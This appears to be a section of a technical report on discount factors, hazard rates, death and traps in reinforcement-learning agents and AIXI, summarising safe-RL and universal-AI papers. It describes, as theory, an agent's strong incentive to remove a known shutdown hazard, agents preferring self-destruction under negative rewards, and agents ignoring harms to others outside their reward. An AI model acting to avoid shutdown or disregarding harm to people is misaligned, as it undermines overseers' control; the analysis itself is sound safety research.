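The hazard acts like a lower discount factor. At γ = 0.99, a hazard of 1% per step has the same effect as lowering γ to 0.9801. A steady reward of 1 is then worth about 50 instead of 100, and the effective horizon falls from 459 steps to 230. The agent will also accept an additional one-off risk of 2% for an extra reward of 1, compared with 1% without the hazard, because it has less future reward to lose.

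Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) show in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* that the match between a hazard and a lower γ holds for every policy, not only for steady rewards. If an agent can't affect the hazard, an observer can't tell from its choices whether it faces one or has a lower γ.

A hazard and a lower discount factor affect an agent's choices differently when the agent can remove the hazard. An agent with γ = 0.99 that faces a 1% hazard per step, such as a known chance of shutdown, values a steady reward of 1 at about 50. So does an agent with γ = 0.9801 that faces no hazard. Suppose both can take a repair action that removes any hazard from the environment. The repair raises the value to 100 for the first agent, so that agent has a strong reason to take it. The second agent gains nothing, because it faces no hazard and its discount factor is part of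 its preferences. It also has no reason to raise its own γ, since a later self with a higher γ would choose policies that the present self rates no better than its own.

Another difference is that observations can change the agent's estimate of h but not γ. An agent that finds its environment safer than it thought lowers its estimate of h and starts to plan further ahead.

An unknown hazard rate can lead to hyperbolic discounting. Fedus and colleagues, following a 1998 result by Sozou, use an exponential distribution with mean k over the hazard rate, which makes the chance of surviving t steps 1/(1 + kt). Sozou proposed that this explains why people reverse their preferences as a reward comes closer. But an agent that learns from its own survival would not do this. With k = 1 per day, an agent that has survived 30 days puts its chance of surviving another at 31/32, so it values tomorrow's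 $110 at about $107 and waits for it instead of taking $100 now. The reversal occurs only if the agent returns to its original beliefs each day, which would make sense if every new choice came with a new unknown hazard.

Fedus and colleagues tested hyperbolic values in a simple world where the agent chooses one of several paths. Path i is i² steps long and ends in a reward of i, and each episode has its own hidden hazard. When the agent's assumed distribution of hazards was correct, the mean squared error of its value estimates was 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for any single discount factor they tried. The advantage nearly vanished when they drew the hazards from a uniform distribution with the same mean (0.235 against 0.266 for γ = 0.975). An agent with γ = 0.975 also chose the best path in the original test, so its less accurate values did not reduce its reward there. The agent could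 limit its exposure by taking a shorter path, but no action changed the hazard, so the experiment could not distinguish a hazard from a preference.

### How the model represents an end

The theory can represent the end of an agent's reward either as a trap that gives a reward of 0 forever or as an environment whose percept probabilities add up to less than 1.

The post *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* points out that a program can output some percepts and then run forever without producing another. AIXI's mixture includes such programs. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explain that the mixture has to keep them because no algorithm can identify every program whose probabilities for the next percept add up to less than 1. If a quarter of the agent's credence is on hypotheses under which the percepts stop now, and the rest is on hypotheses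 under which another percept is certain, the mixture's probabilities for the next percept add up to 0.75.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing 0.25 of probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. Death here means that the agent receives no new percept, so its policy has nothing to act on.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* models death as missing probability. The probabilities of the agent's next percepts sum to less than 1, and the shortfall is the chance that it dies. The paper proves that this kind of death is equivalent to a trap with zero reward. The proof adds a "death percept" to the environment that receives all the missing probability, gives a reward of 0, and repeats forever once it has appeared. Every policy keeps its value, because a missing branch and an endless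 run of zeros both add nothing to expected reward. An agent can therefore account for its own death when planning without representing death explicitly.

The proof uses the recursive definition of value because the unrolled formula can't rank policies over an infinite horizon under a constant hazard. Even if the hazard is one in a billion, the chance of surviving forever is 0, so the unrolled formula gives every policy a value of 0.

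### When every reward is negative

Death has a value of 0 in this model, even if a designer shifts all the other rewards up or down. Consider an agent with γ = 0.9 that earns 0.6 per step, so that continuing is worth 6. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the agent earns −0.4 per step and continuing is worth −4, so the agent prefers to die. At γ = 0.99, continuing is worth −40, so a more patient agent prefers death more strongly.

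Martin and colleagues prove the general version for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it immediately, as long as some other action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Both theorems cover only certain and immediate death, so they don't rule out an agent with positive rewards accepting a 1% risk of death for an extra reward.

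In an environment that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1−γ) to the value of every policy, so their ranking stays the same. If the agent can die, it collects the constant only while it is alive. A positive c therefore favours policies that keep the agent alive longer, while a negative c favours policies that lead to an earlier death.

Even a shift that leaves all rewards positive can make an agent much more cautious. If a designer adds 9 to every reward, an agent that earned 1 per step now earns 10, while the one-off offer still adds only 1. At γ = 0.99, the highest acceptable risk falls from 1% to 0.1%, the same effect as raising γ to 0.999. So γ alone doesn't determine how much risk of death an agent will accept. A designer can avoid the effect by including an explicit death state and shifting its reward along with the others.

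Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that negative rewards might serve as a safeguard, because they would give an agent a reason to destroy itself once it became capable enough. Its designers would not have to specify a condition for it to obey. They acknowledge that such an agent would be dangerous and that giving it a safe way to end itself is a significant design problem. This problem seems serious because an agent whose only goal is to end soon has no reason to avoid harming others in the process.

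### What survival teaches the agent

A Bayesian agent can observe its own survival but never its own death. Suppose it considers two environments equally likely, and both produce the same percepts, but the risky one has a 10% chance of ending at each step and the safe one never ends. Each step the agent survives multiplies the weight of the risky environment, relative to the safe one, by 0.9. After 20 steps, the weight on the risky environment has fallen from 50% to 11%, and the agent's estimate of the chance of ending at the next step has fallen from 5% to 1.1%.

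Martin and colleagues prove that this happens in general. They compare any risky environment with a safe version of it, in which the percept probabilities are scaled up to sum to 1. The ratio of the agent's credence in the risky environment to its credence in the safe one never rises, and it falls whenever the agent survives a real risk. If the agent uses AIXI's prior, its estimate of the chance that its actions will kill it tends to 0 as it ages, whatever the true chance is.

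The update is correct. If half of a large group of agents started in each environment, 89% of those still alive after 20 steps would be in the safe one. The belief is wrong only for the survivors in the risky environment. When the danger is constant, the limit also applies to very few agents, since only 12% of those facing a 10% hazard per step survive 20 steps.

This mistaken belief can make a survivor too cautious about other risks. At γ = 0.99, it values a steady reward of 1 at about 90, though the stream is worth about 9. It therefore refuses a separate one-off risk of 2% for an extra reward of 1, while an agent that knew the true hazard would accept up to 12%. It also greatly undervalues repairing the hazard it actually faces.

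The agent becomes confident of surviving only the actions it has tried. In another example from Martin and colleagues, one action is always safe and the other amounts to jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it gets no evidence that jumping is harmless. Its credence in the environment where jumping is deadly therefore does not fall relative to its credence in an otherwise identical environment where jumping is safe. AIXI becomes sure that it will live forever, but it doesn't conclude that it would survive a jump.

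### The perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the value of a risky policy with an environment they call "perilous". At each step the agent chooses action 1, for a reward of 1, or action 2, for a reward of 2. Action 2 also has a 50% chance of ending the history before the agent receives that step's reward.

In the paper, the first step has a weight of 1/2, and each later step has half the weight of the one before. Always choosing action 1 is therefore worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Under "always 2", the agent has a 1/2 chance of surviving each step, so it gets the reward at step t with probability 1/2^t. This policy is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3. On this report's scale, where the first step has weight 1, the values double to 2 and 4/3.

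The agent prefers the safe action, action 1, at every γ above 0. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 with certainty. Action 2 gives a reward of 2 half the time, which also averages 1, so taking it would risk the agent's future rewards without increasing its expected immediate reward.

The choice becomes a trade-off if the double reward arrives before the even chance of ending. "Always 2" is then worth V = 2 + ½γV, or 2/(1 − γ/2). This is more than the safe policy's 1/(1−γ) when γ is below 2/3, the same threshold that the break-even formula gives for q = 1/2. At γ = 0.5, the risky policy is worth 2.67 and the safe one 2. At γ = 0.9, they are worth 3.64 and 10. An impatient agent's choice can therefore depend on whether the possible ending comes before or after the reward within a single step.

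### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that missing probability should count as death. A hypothesis that stops predicting may describe a world in which the agent dies, or it may be a program that has got stuck while the world goes on. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the real chance of death. In a post about the paper, *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth writes that he doesn't think interpreting it as death has been sufficiently justified.

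Wyeth and Hutter propose treating the mixture's missing probability as ignorance about what happens next. The agent considers every complete probability distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the mixture does. These distributions form a credal set, and they can assign the missing probability to any continuation of the history. Wyeth and Hutter value each policy with the Choquet integral, which here equals the policy's lowest expected value over the set. The agent chooses the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

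If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever. An end has the same value under the death reading, so the standard AIXI, with rewards between 0 and 1, acts the same way on either reading. The two readings differ when the lowest reward is not 0.

The lowest reward in the perilous environment is 1, so the worst that can follow when the prediction stops is 1 per step, the same as the safe action gives. The table compares this with the death reading and with normalisation, a common alternative that ignores hypotheses once they stop predicting and scales up the rest. "Always 1" is worth 2 at γ = 0.5 and 10 at γ = 0.9 in every row.

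| Treatment of the even chance of ending | "Always 2" at γ = 0.5 | "Always 2" at γ = 0.9 | When "always 2" is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death before the reward | 1.33 | 1.82 | Never |
| Death after the reward | 2.67 | 3.64 | γ below 2/3 |
| Ignorance, judged by the worst case | 2.67 | 10.91 | At every γ |
| Normalisation | 4 | 20 | At every γ |

If the 50% chance of ending is a real danger, even a very patient agent will take that risk at every step under either the ignorance reading or normalisation. A high discount factor γ protects the agent only if its model counts the end as a loss.

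Under the ignorance reading, an agent with rewards between −1 and 0 no longer finds an end attractive, because it expects −1 per step after the predictions stop. Adding a constant to every reward also shifts the worst continuation, so every policy's value changes by the same amount and the agent's choices stay the same. But those choices depend on which rewards the designer lists as possible. If the list for the perilous environment included 0, the value of "always 2" would drop back to 1.33 at γ = 0.5, even though neither action ever gives a reward of 0.

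Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and they suggest looking for a well-founded form of normalisation instead. Their version of AIXI can maximise any continuous utility function over histories, so a designer who accepts the death reading can decide how good or bad each possible ending is, rather than leaving its value at 0.

The readings also differ in what a program can compute. When rewards are never negative and can be 0, a program can approach the standard value of a policy from below, because each further percept it considers can only add to the sum. Negative rewards can lower the sum, so this method generally fails under the death reading. The worst-case value avoids the problem for a wide class of utility functions, because the program starts by assuming the worst continuation and anything it finds later can only raise its estimate.

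Wyeth and Hutter's result has little practical benefit. It does not directly improve on Leike and Hutter's near-optimal version of AIXI, which already needs only limit computability. But it can help prove that AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on program length and computing time, converges.

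## Harms that arrive late

An agent that is careful about its own survival may still accept serious harm if the harm comes late enough. Suppose an action brings an extra reward of g now and a loss of L after d steps. At the moment of choice the loss has weight γᵈ, so the agent takes the action whenever:

g > γᵈL

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a delay of d = 1,000 steps, the loss has to be about 23,000 times the gain to deter the agent, but at γ = 0.999 it has to be only about 2.7 times the gain. If the loss is only possible, the agent multiplies its size, L, by its probability.

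Even permanent harm can carry little weight if it starts late. A loss of 1 at every step, starting 1,000 steps from now, lowers the discounted return by 0.0043 at γ = 0.99 and by 368 at γ = 0.999.

The rule matters most when the agent has to act long before the harm. If a payment of 1 at any time before a loss of 100 would prevent it, an agent with γ = 0.99 plans to pay at the last possible step and follows through. But if the last chance to pay comes 459 or more steps before the loss, the agent never pays.

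Discounting can also make an agent accept a small cost forever to avoid a larger, temporary one. Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 1 per step while it walks to a goal, where its costs stop, and 0.5 per step while it stands still. At γ = 0.99, it never sets off if the goal is 69 or more steps away. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) analyses when discounting makes an agent fail to reach its goal. It recommends minimising the true cost, such as time or energy, and ending the problem at the goal, which keeps the total cost finite without a discount factor.

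### Disasters outside the reward

An agent may neglect a disaster because it lies beyond the horizon or because the reward doesn't include it. (The agent may also not expect the disaster, which is a matter of belief.) Suppose that running a water pump fast will empty a reservoir in 1,000 steps. The agent's reward will then fall, so a high enough γ will make it slow the pump down. Now suppose that fast pumping floods a neighbour's cellar, but the reward depends only on the water delivered. The flood adds nothing to the agent's discounted sum of rewards at any γ, even if it happens at the next step.

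Raising γ can make the second problem worse. Suppose the agent can dig a channel that lowers its reward by 5 now, raises it by 0.1 at every later step and floods the cellar. The agent will dig if 0.1γ/(1−γ) is more than 5, which requires γ above about 0.98. An agent with γ = 0.99 therefore digs, while one with γ = 0.9 does not.

### How large a penalty has to be

A designer can add a penalty for a disaster to the reward, but discounting shrinks that penalty the later the disaster comes. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, work out how large the penalty must be. They give the example of a car that hasn't yet hit a pedestrian but is going too fast for any action to prevent the collision.

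In the model, the environment is deterministic, rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and an unsafe state gives a reward of −C at every step forever. Suppose an action makes such a state unavoidable within H steps.

1. At best, the agent earns r_max for H steps and −C afterwards. This is worth [r_max(1−γᴴ) − Cγᴴ]/(1−γ).
2. An agent that stays safe forever earns at least r_min per step, which is worth r_min/(1−γ).
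3. The second value is larger than the first if C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

A penalty above this level deters the agent whatever the other rewards are. A smaller one can be enough if the safe option pays more than the minimum. With rewards between 0 and 1, the formula gives these thresholds for the per-step penalty:

| γ | H = 10 | H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.87 | about 6 × 10⁴⁵ |
| 0.99 | 0.11 | about 23,000 |
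| 0.999 | 0.01 | 1.7 |

Since the agent incurs the penalty forever, the thresholds at γ = 0.99 are equivalent to one-time penalties of about 11 and about 2.3 million on reaching the unsafe state.

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove that some finite penalty for failure is always large enough in deterministic systems, provided there is a limit on how long an unavoidable failure can take to arrive. The penalty their proof requires grows exponentially with that limit. A larger penalty than necessary does no harm in theory, but they warn that an enormous one may lead to poor exploration and numerical problems in practice.

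Thomas and colleagues tested their method on four simulated robots that had to move forward without falling over or, in one case, touching the ground with their head. The agent learned a model of its own movements, used it to look 10 steps ahead, and set C by the formula, with γ = 0.99. It earned at least as much reward as the earlier safety methods they compared it with, and had a fraction of the violations. The earlier methods used discount factors of only 0.5 or 0.6 for safety, so their 1% horizons were 7 to 10 steps.

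These experiments support the method where failure follows quickly, but at H = 10 and γ = 0.99, discounting reduces the penalty's weight by only about a tenth. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports no significant change in the number of failures in other control tasks when γ was 0.98 or 0.995. These results don't carry over to harms that take a thousand steps to arrive.

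Penalties are harder to set when outcomes are random. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random environments, where a "safe" action may carry a risk of up to p. The extension requires qγᴴ to be greater than p, where q is the lowest chance that a bad action leads to failure within H steps. But they also note that q can't exceed p, so the condition never holds and the sketch yields no usable penalty.

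### Limits on the chance of failure

A penalty is also a poor way to allow a fixed amount of risk. Suppose an action brings a reward of 1 and then certain failure, and the designers will tolerate failure in 10% of runs. The agent should take the action with probability 0.1. But it always takes the action if the penalty is worth less than 1, and never does if the penalty is worth more. At exactly 1, it is indifferent between all probabilities. Massiani and colleagues use a similar example to argue that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow some risk.

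The usual alternative is to maximise reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit. The standard version, which *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses, limits the expected discounted cost. If failure costs 1 and can happen only once, a failure that is certain to happen at step t counts as γᵗ. At γ = 0.99, a limit of 0.01 therefore permits a policy that is certain to fail, as long as it fails at step 459 or later. It also permits a constant hazard of 1 in 10,000 per step, which makes failure 63% likely within 10,000 steps. An agent that maximises reward under such a limit has a reason to postpone danger instead of avoiding it, because each delay of 69 steps halves the discounted cost of a failure.

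*ProSh* (2025) gives cost its own discount factor and notes that designers often set it higher than the one for reward. Even with a cost discount factor of 0.999, the same 1% limit on discounted cost permits a failure that is certain to happen, provided it happens at step 4,603 or later.

If the limit on discounted risk is exactly zero, discounting can't hide late failures, because every γᵗ is positive and any chance of failure, however late, breaks the limit. *SB-TRPO* (2025) recommends a limit of zero on the grounds that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable in truly safety-critical uses. But if every available policy carries some risk, none can meet the limit, and the designer again has to decide how much risk to allow and over what period.

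Recent work therefore also limits the chance of failure over a whole run. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) requires that, with probability at least 1−δ, the agent stays safe at every step of a run. Learning directly from this condition tended to stall, possibly because a single pass-or-fail result per run gives the learner little information. The experiments used a substitute condition that assigns a penalty of about 1 to each unsafe step and limits the average penalty over n steps to δ/n.

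Without discounting, the substitute keeps the expected number of unsafe steps at or below δ. The chance of at least one unsafe step can't exceed that number, so the original condition holds. With discounting, late failures count for less, so the guarantee weakens. Mestres and colleagues derive the exact factor by which it weakens, which is the average of 1/γᵏ over the n steps, with k running from 0 to n−1. The table shows the resulting upper bound on the chance of failure for a limit of 1%.

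| Length of run | γ = 1 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 steps | 1% | 1.3% | 30% |
| 1,000 steps | 1% | 1.7% | No guarantee |

The worst case is an agent that fails only at the last step. A designer can restore the full guarantee by dividing the allowance by the same factor, but the agent must then be much more cautious early in the run.

The researchers trained a humanoid robot to walk, squat and crawl, and a small drone to avoid obstacles. In simulation, their method broke the safety limits less often than PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and earned comparable reward. The learned policies also worked on the real machines. For squatting, PPO with a safety penalty did about as well once the researchers had found the right penalty, which they could not have known in advance. They acknowledge that the experiments did not meet some of the theory's assumptions. The runs lasted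 only 10 seconds (500 steps for the humanoid and 1,000 for the drone), so the experiments did not test slow harms.

Other designs use a hard cut-off. For each action, *RECREG* (2026) estimates the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps if the agent then follows its safest policy. Failures within that window are not discounted, and later ones are ignored, so the designer still has to choose a horizon. Another design, in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), limits the worst cost in a run instead of the total, but still calculates that worst cost with a discounted recursion.

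*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) classes an AI agent's run on a long task as unsafe from the first violation, even if the agent later repairs the damage. It counts opportunities for a violation rather than steps. Small risks add up across these opportunities, as they did for the agent that accepted a 1% risk at every step. A discounted sum would give later opportunities less weight, though a violation there may do just as much damage.

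### Time preference and attitude to risk

Removing discounting from a safety limit doesn't make an agent averse to rare disasters. Discounting expresses time preference, or how much less a reward counts for coming later. Attitude to risk is how an agent values a gamble compared with receiving the gamble's average for certain. Expectimax is neutral to risk in reward because it uses only the average. It treats a certain loss of 1 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million as equally bad. Delaying both by d steps multiplies both by γᵈ, so they remain equal. A designer can enlarge the penalty for a particular disaster, but the agent will still treat a penalty ten times as large at a tenth of the probability as equally bad.

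A limit on expected cost is neutral in the same way. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, note that if 90 runs have a cost of 0 and 10 have a cost of 100, the average is 10, well within a limit of 25. They tested five standard safety algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, with a limit of 25 on the average undiscounted cost of a whole run. The average cost of the worst tenth of runs was 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. Most of the policies also exceeded the limit on average cost across all runs. On one task, the algorithm CPO met the limit with an average of 19, but its worst tenth of runs averaged 139.

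Constraining the worst runs directly did not always help. When Tetteh and Fleming tried four stricter kinds of constraint on the navigation tasks with many hazards, the agents stopped earning reward before their worst runs came within the limit. On simulated running tasks, several methods brought the worst runs within the limit and kept the reward. The researchers suggest that success depends on whether the agent can often produce runs that are both safe and rewarding.

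Moghimi and colleagues give time preference and attitude to risk separate settings. The designer chooses a discount function and, independently, a risk measure to apply to the total discounted reward G of a whole run. One such measure is the entropic value:

−(1/β) · ln E[e^(−βG)]

When β is close to 0, the measure is close to the average of G, and as β grows, bad outcomes count for more. Moghimi and colleagues' agent has to learn the whole probability distribution of future reward, because the measure can't be calculated from the average alone. The agent also keeps a running total of past reward, called its stock, and rescales it at each step to allow for discounting. The stock and the distribution of future reward together give the distribution of the run's total, so the agent can judge each choice by its effect on the whole run. Moghimi and colleagues prove that backward induction then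 finds an optimal policy if the run has a known, finite length.

A grid example illustrates the separation. The agent commits to one of six targets, the nearest of which takes 2 moves to reach, and each further target takes 2 more moves than the one before it. One target gives a guaranteed reward of 20, and each of the others gives one of two equally likely rewards. The table shows the best choice for each combination of settings.

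| Attitude to risk | Geometric, γ = 0.8 | Hyperbolic, κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 70 or 0, after 4 moves | 40 or 0, after 2 moves |
| Averse, β = 0.5 | 40 or 10, after 6 moves | 70 or 20, after 10 moves |
| More averse, β = 1.5 | 20 for certain, after 8 moves | 40 or 30, after 12 moves |

No discount factor makes a risk-neutral agent choose the certain 20, because the gamble on 70 or 0 averages 35 and comes sooner. As γ rises, the risk-neutral agent switches from the nearest target to the second at about 0.76, and to the fifth at about 0.96. It never chooses the third, fourth or sixth.

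In a simulated investment problem with an early and a late savings goal, the risk-averse agents chose more conservative portfolios and typically paid for only one goal. The evidence for how the method handles risk comes mainly from small problems like this one, since the Atari comparison tested time consistency. So far, the method handles only discrete actions.

Even when discounting and risk aversion are set separately, discounting affects how much risk aversion matters. Moghimi and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of smooth risk measures, the agent's choices approach those of a risk-neutral agent as time passes, because discounting makes the remaining stakes small. For example, under the entropic measure with β = 0.5, a 1% chance of losing 100 now is equivalent to a certain loss of about 91. If the loss would come 459 steps later, at γ = 0.99, the equivalent certain loss is 0.013,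 little more than the 0.010 a risk-neutral agent would assign. Measures that consider only the worst share of outcomes can fail differently, because an agent that has accumulated enough reward may become indifferent to everything that follows.

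## Exploration, traps and wrong beliefs

An agent that doesn't know its environment may be unable to find out what an action does without risking all its future reward. Suppose it earns a familiar reward of 0.6 per step and has one untried option. With probability 0.2 the option pays 1 at every step, and otherwise it is a trap that pays 0 forever. The option pays only 0.2 per step on average, so the agent declines it. This holds at every discount factor γ, because the possible gain and the possible loss fall on the same steps and γ weights them equally. If the agent could return to the familiar reward after a failed try, it would try the option at any γ above 5/6.

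The agent enters exactly when its credence in the good outcome is above 0.6, whatever the value of γ. If it wrongly puts that credence at 0.7, it enters the trap whether γ is 0.1 or 0.999.

The discount factor matters again if the agent can investigate safely. Suppose it can use one step, without reward, to inspect the option and find out whether it is a trap. From the next step on, it averages 0.68 per step, as it did after a reversible try. Inspecting is therefore worth 0.68γ/(1−γ), which exceeds the 0.6/(1−γ) from declining when γ is above about 0.88. Without an inspection, an agent that declines never learns whether the option was a trap.

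### What the agent learns

The agent that keeps taking 0.6 is not mistaken about its own prospects. It expects 0.6 per step and gets it, while its credence in the good outcome stays at 0.2 forever. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, restate a general theorem of Hutter's about this. If the true environment μ is among the agent's candidates and the agent follows its policy π, then with probability 1 the value of π in the mixture ξ converges to its value in μ:

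V(π in ξ) − V(π in μ) → 0

This property, on-policy convergence, covers only the policy that the agent follows. Its estimates for actions it avoids can stay wrong forever.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers a policy that the agent follows only in occasional bursts. It proves that predictions for this policy become accurate over any fixed number of steps, but doesn't prove this for the whole future at once. To extend the result from predictions to values, the proof requires a discount function whose effective horizon stays bounded as the agent ages.

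Geometric discounting meets this condition, but power discounting does not. A 1962 theorem by Blackwell and Dubins gives accurate predictions over the whole future for the policy an agent always follows, so the value converges even if the horizon grows.

### Stopping too soon

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI's shortfall from the best achievable value, averaged over time, would shrink to 0 in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) reports that he showed no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior can reduce this average shortfall to 0 throughout the class of all computable environments, including random ones. The main idea of the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring, so an action it has abandoned could start to yield more reward without AIXI detecting the change.

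An example by Cohen and colleagues shows how exploration ends. An agent chooses between an action that always gives a reward of ½ and one that gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from that step on. The agent has credence ½ that the second action will never give a reward, and credence 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) that the rewards start at step i, for each i = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

At γ = 0.9, trying the second action at step 0 is worthwhile. It yields a reward immediately with probability ¼, so a single try is worth at least 5.875, compared with 5 for never trying. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, that rules out every starting step up to 100 and leaves a credence of only 1/103 that the action will ever yield a reward. Another try is then worth at most about 4.55, so the agent takes ½ per step for the rest of its life and never finds out if the second action starts to yield rewards at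 step 150.

Extending their calculation to other discount factors shows that patience delays the end of exploration but does not prevent it. A failed try is certain to be the last if it comes at or after step 9 for γ = 0.9, step 99 for γ = 0.99, and step 999 for γ = 0.999.

### Priors that forbid exploration

The agent in that example had a reasonable prior and some evidence, but Leike and Hutter show that a badly chosen prior can stop AIXI from exploring at all. Their "dogmatic prior" starts from an ordinary universal mixture ξ and any computable policy π, however poor. It adds an environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates, this environment gives a reward of 0 at that step and every later one, an outcome they call "hell".

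The new prior gives the hell environment weight ½ and ξ weight ε/2, where ε is a small positive number. While the agent obeys π, both parts predict the same percepts, so the agent's relative credence in them never changes. At ε = 0.01, the agent stays about 99% sure that disobedience leads to hell. On the 0-to-1 scale, deviating is worth at most ε/(1+ε), or about 0.0099, so the agent obeys as long as it expects a value above 0.01 from following π.

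This prior still gives every computable environment some weight, so it is universal. It corresponds to a universal Turing machine that can run any ordinary machine's program with about 7 extra bits when ε = 0.01. Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, but no one has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to define one as remarkable but unsuccessful.

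Another defect in the prior can make every policy optimal for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. Leike and Hutter construct such an "indifference prior" by scrambling the agent's first m actions with every possible string of m bits, all equally weighted, so that the agent's predictions don't depend on what it does. The prior has this effect only for the lifetime it was built for.

One illustration of the dogmatic prior uses a task in which the agent earns 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly and 0 for each error. If the policy π is right only about every third bit, an agent following it averages 1/3, which is worse than guessing at random. Once the agent has learned the pattern, its expected value is lowest just before two errors, when it equals γ²/(1+γ+γ²) on the 0-to-1 scale. This is 0.30 at γ = 0.9 and 0.14 at γ = 0.5, both far above 0.01, the threshold below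 which the agent is no longer guaranteed to follow π. The value falls below that threshold only when γ is about 0.1 or less.

Leike and Hutter note that AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction with a horizon of one step, which they attribute to the agent being too short-sighted for any threat of hell to deter it. When it expects π to be wrong, obeying earns almost no reward at that step, and the zero rewards at later steps don't affect its choice. It therefore deviates and discovers that hell doesn't follow. But this escape depends on the task, because the zero rewards begin with the disobedient step itself. Even a one-step agent will therefore stick to a mediocre action that gives a small reward every time.

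### Which agents become optimal

Adding exploration to a Bayesian agent can remove its dependence on the prior in the long run. Lattimore and Hutter define two standards for this, based on the gap between the value of the agent's policy and the best value still achievable from its present history. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap tends to 0 in every environment of a given class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over time tends to 0, which allows infinitely many serious mistakes as long as they become rare enough.

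They study policies without randomness in the class of all deterministic computable environments. What is possible there depends on the discount function:

| Discount weights | Effective horizon | Strong optimality | Weak optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| γᵗ | Constant | Impossible | Possible, but no program can compute the policy |
| 1/(t(t+1)) | Grows in proportion to age | Impossible | Impossible |

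The proof for strong optimality uses two actions, "up", which gives a reward of ½, and "down", which gives 0. Each long run of "down" lowers the agent's value, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making such runs. A run counts as long at three steps when γ = 0.9 and at 29 steps when γ = 0.99. A second environment looks the same until the agent completes one more long run, after which "down" gives a reward of 1 forever. The agent never completes that run and keeps receiving ½, although always choosing "down" would have had a value of at least ¾ on the 0-to-1 scale.

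A weakly optimal agent may keep running such tests, provided they take up a shrinking share of its time. This is possible under geometric discounting because the tests don't have to get longer as the agent ages. With the weights 1/(t(t+1)), which are close to power discounting with exponent 2, a test that starts at step t may have to last until step 2t. An agent that runs infinitely many tests this long loses too much on average, but if it stops testing, it can miss a permanent improvement.

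Lattimore and Hutter's policy for geometric discounting explores in bursts of random actions. A burst begins at step k with probability 1/k and lasts about log k steps. Between bursts, the policy acts optimally for the first environment on a fixed list that fits the history. In its first million steps, it would begin about 14 bursts and explore for roughly 100 steps in all. The policy draws random numbers, but Lattimore and Hutter say that a suitable fixed sequence can replace them.

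Randomness also makes strong optimality possible. Cohen and colleagues describe Inq, an agent from earlier work that explores when it expects to learn a lot. The probability that Inq explores falls to 0, as does the expected loss of reward from exploring, but Inq never permanently stops exploring. It is strongly asymptotically optimal under geometric and similar discounting.

Neither standard penalises an agent for falling into a trap, because both compare its performance only with what it could still achieve. An agent that enters the trap in the opening example immediately counts as optimal, since every policy there earns 0. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and consider it apparently unavoidable when an agent learns in environments where some mistakes are permanent.

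### Trying everything

Cohen and colleagues prove that an asymptotically optimal agent, one guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment, must eventually make such mistakes if they remain possible. The theorem's one assumption about the true environment, which they call "No Heaven", is that the agent's value on the 0-to-1 scale does not approach 1, so nearly perfect reward forever is out of reach.

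In the theorem, an event is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring, and if following some computable policy for a fixed number of steps from there would cause the event with at least a fixed positive probability. For a strongly optimal agent, every event either happens or stops being accessible in this sense, with probability 1. The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, because the situation must recur in a positive share of all steps for the event to count as accessible.

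The proof has two stages:

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only n times, although the opportunity keeps coming up. There is a computable environment that matches the true one until the next try and gives a reward of 1 forever after it. The agent's experience is the same in both, so in that environment it keeps passing up a value of 1 for something lower. It is then not asymptotically optimal, which contradicts the assumption. It must therefore try every computable course of action infinitely often.
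2. If each try has a chance of at least p of causing the event, the chance of avoiding it through n tries is at most (1−p)ⁿ, which tends to 0.

When the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning it can no longer reach a state of destruction. The theorem holds for any discount schedule the definitions allow, so no choice of γ gives an agent both the guarantee and safety.

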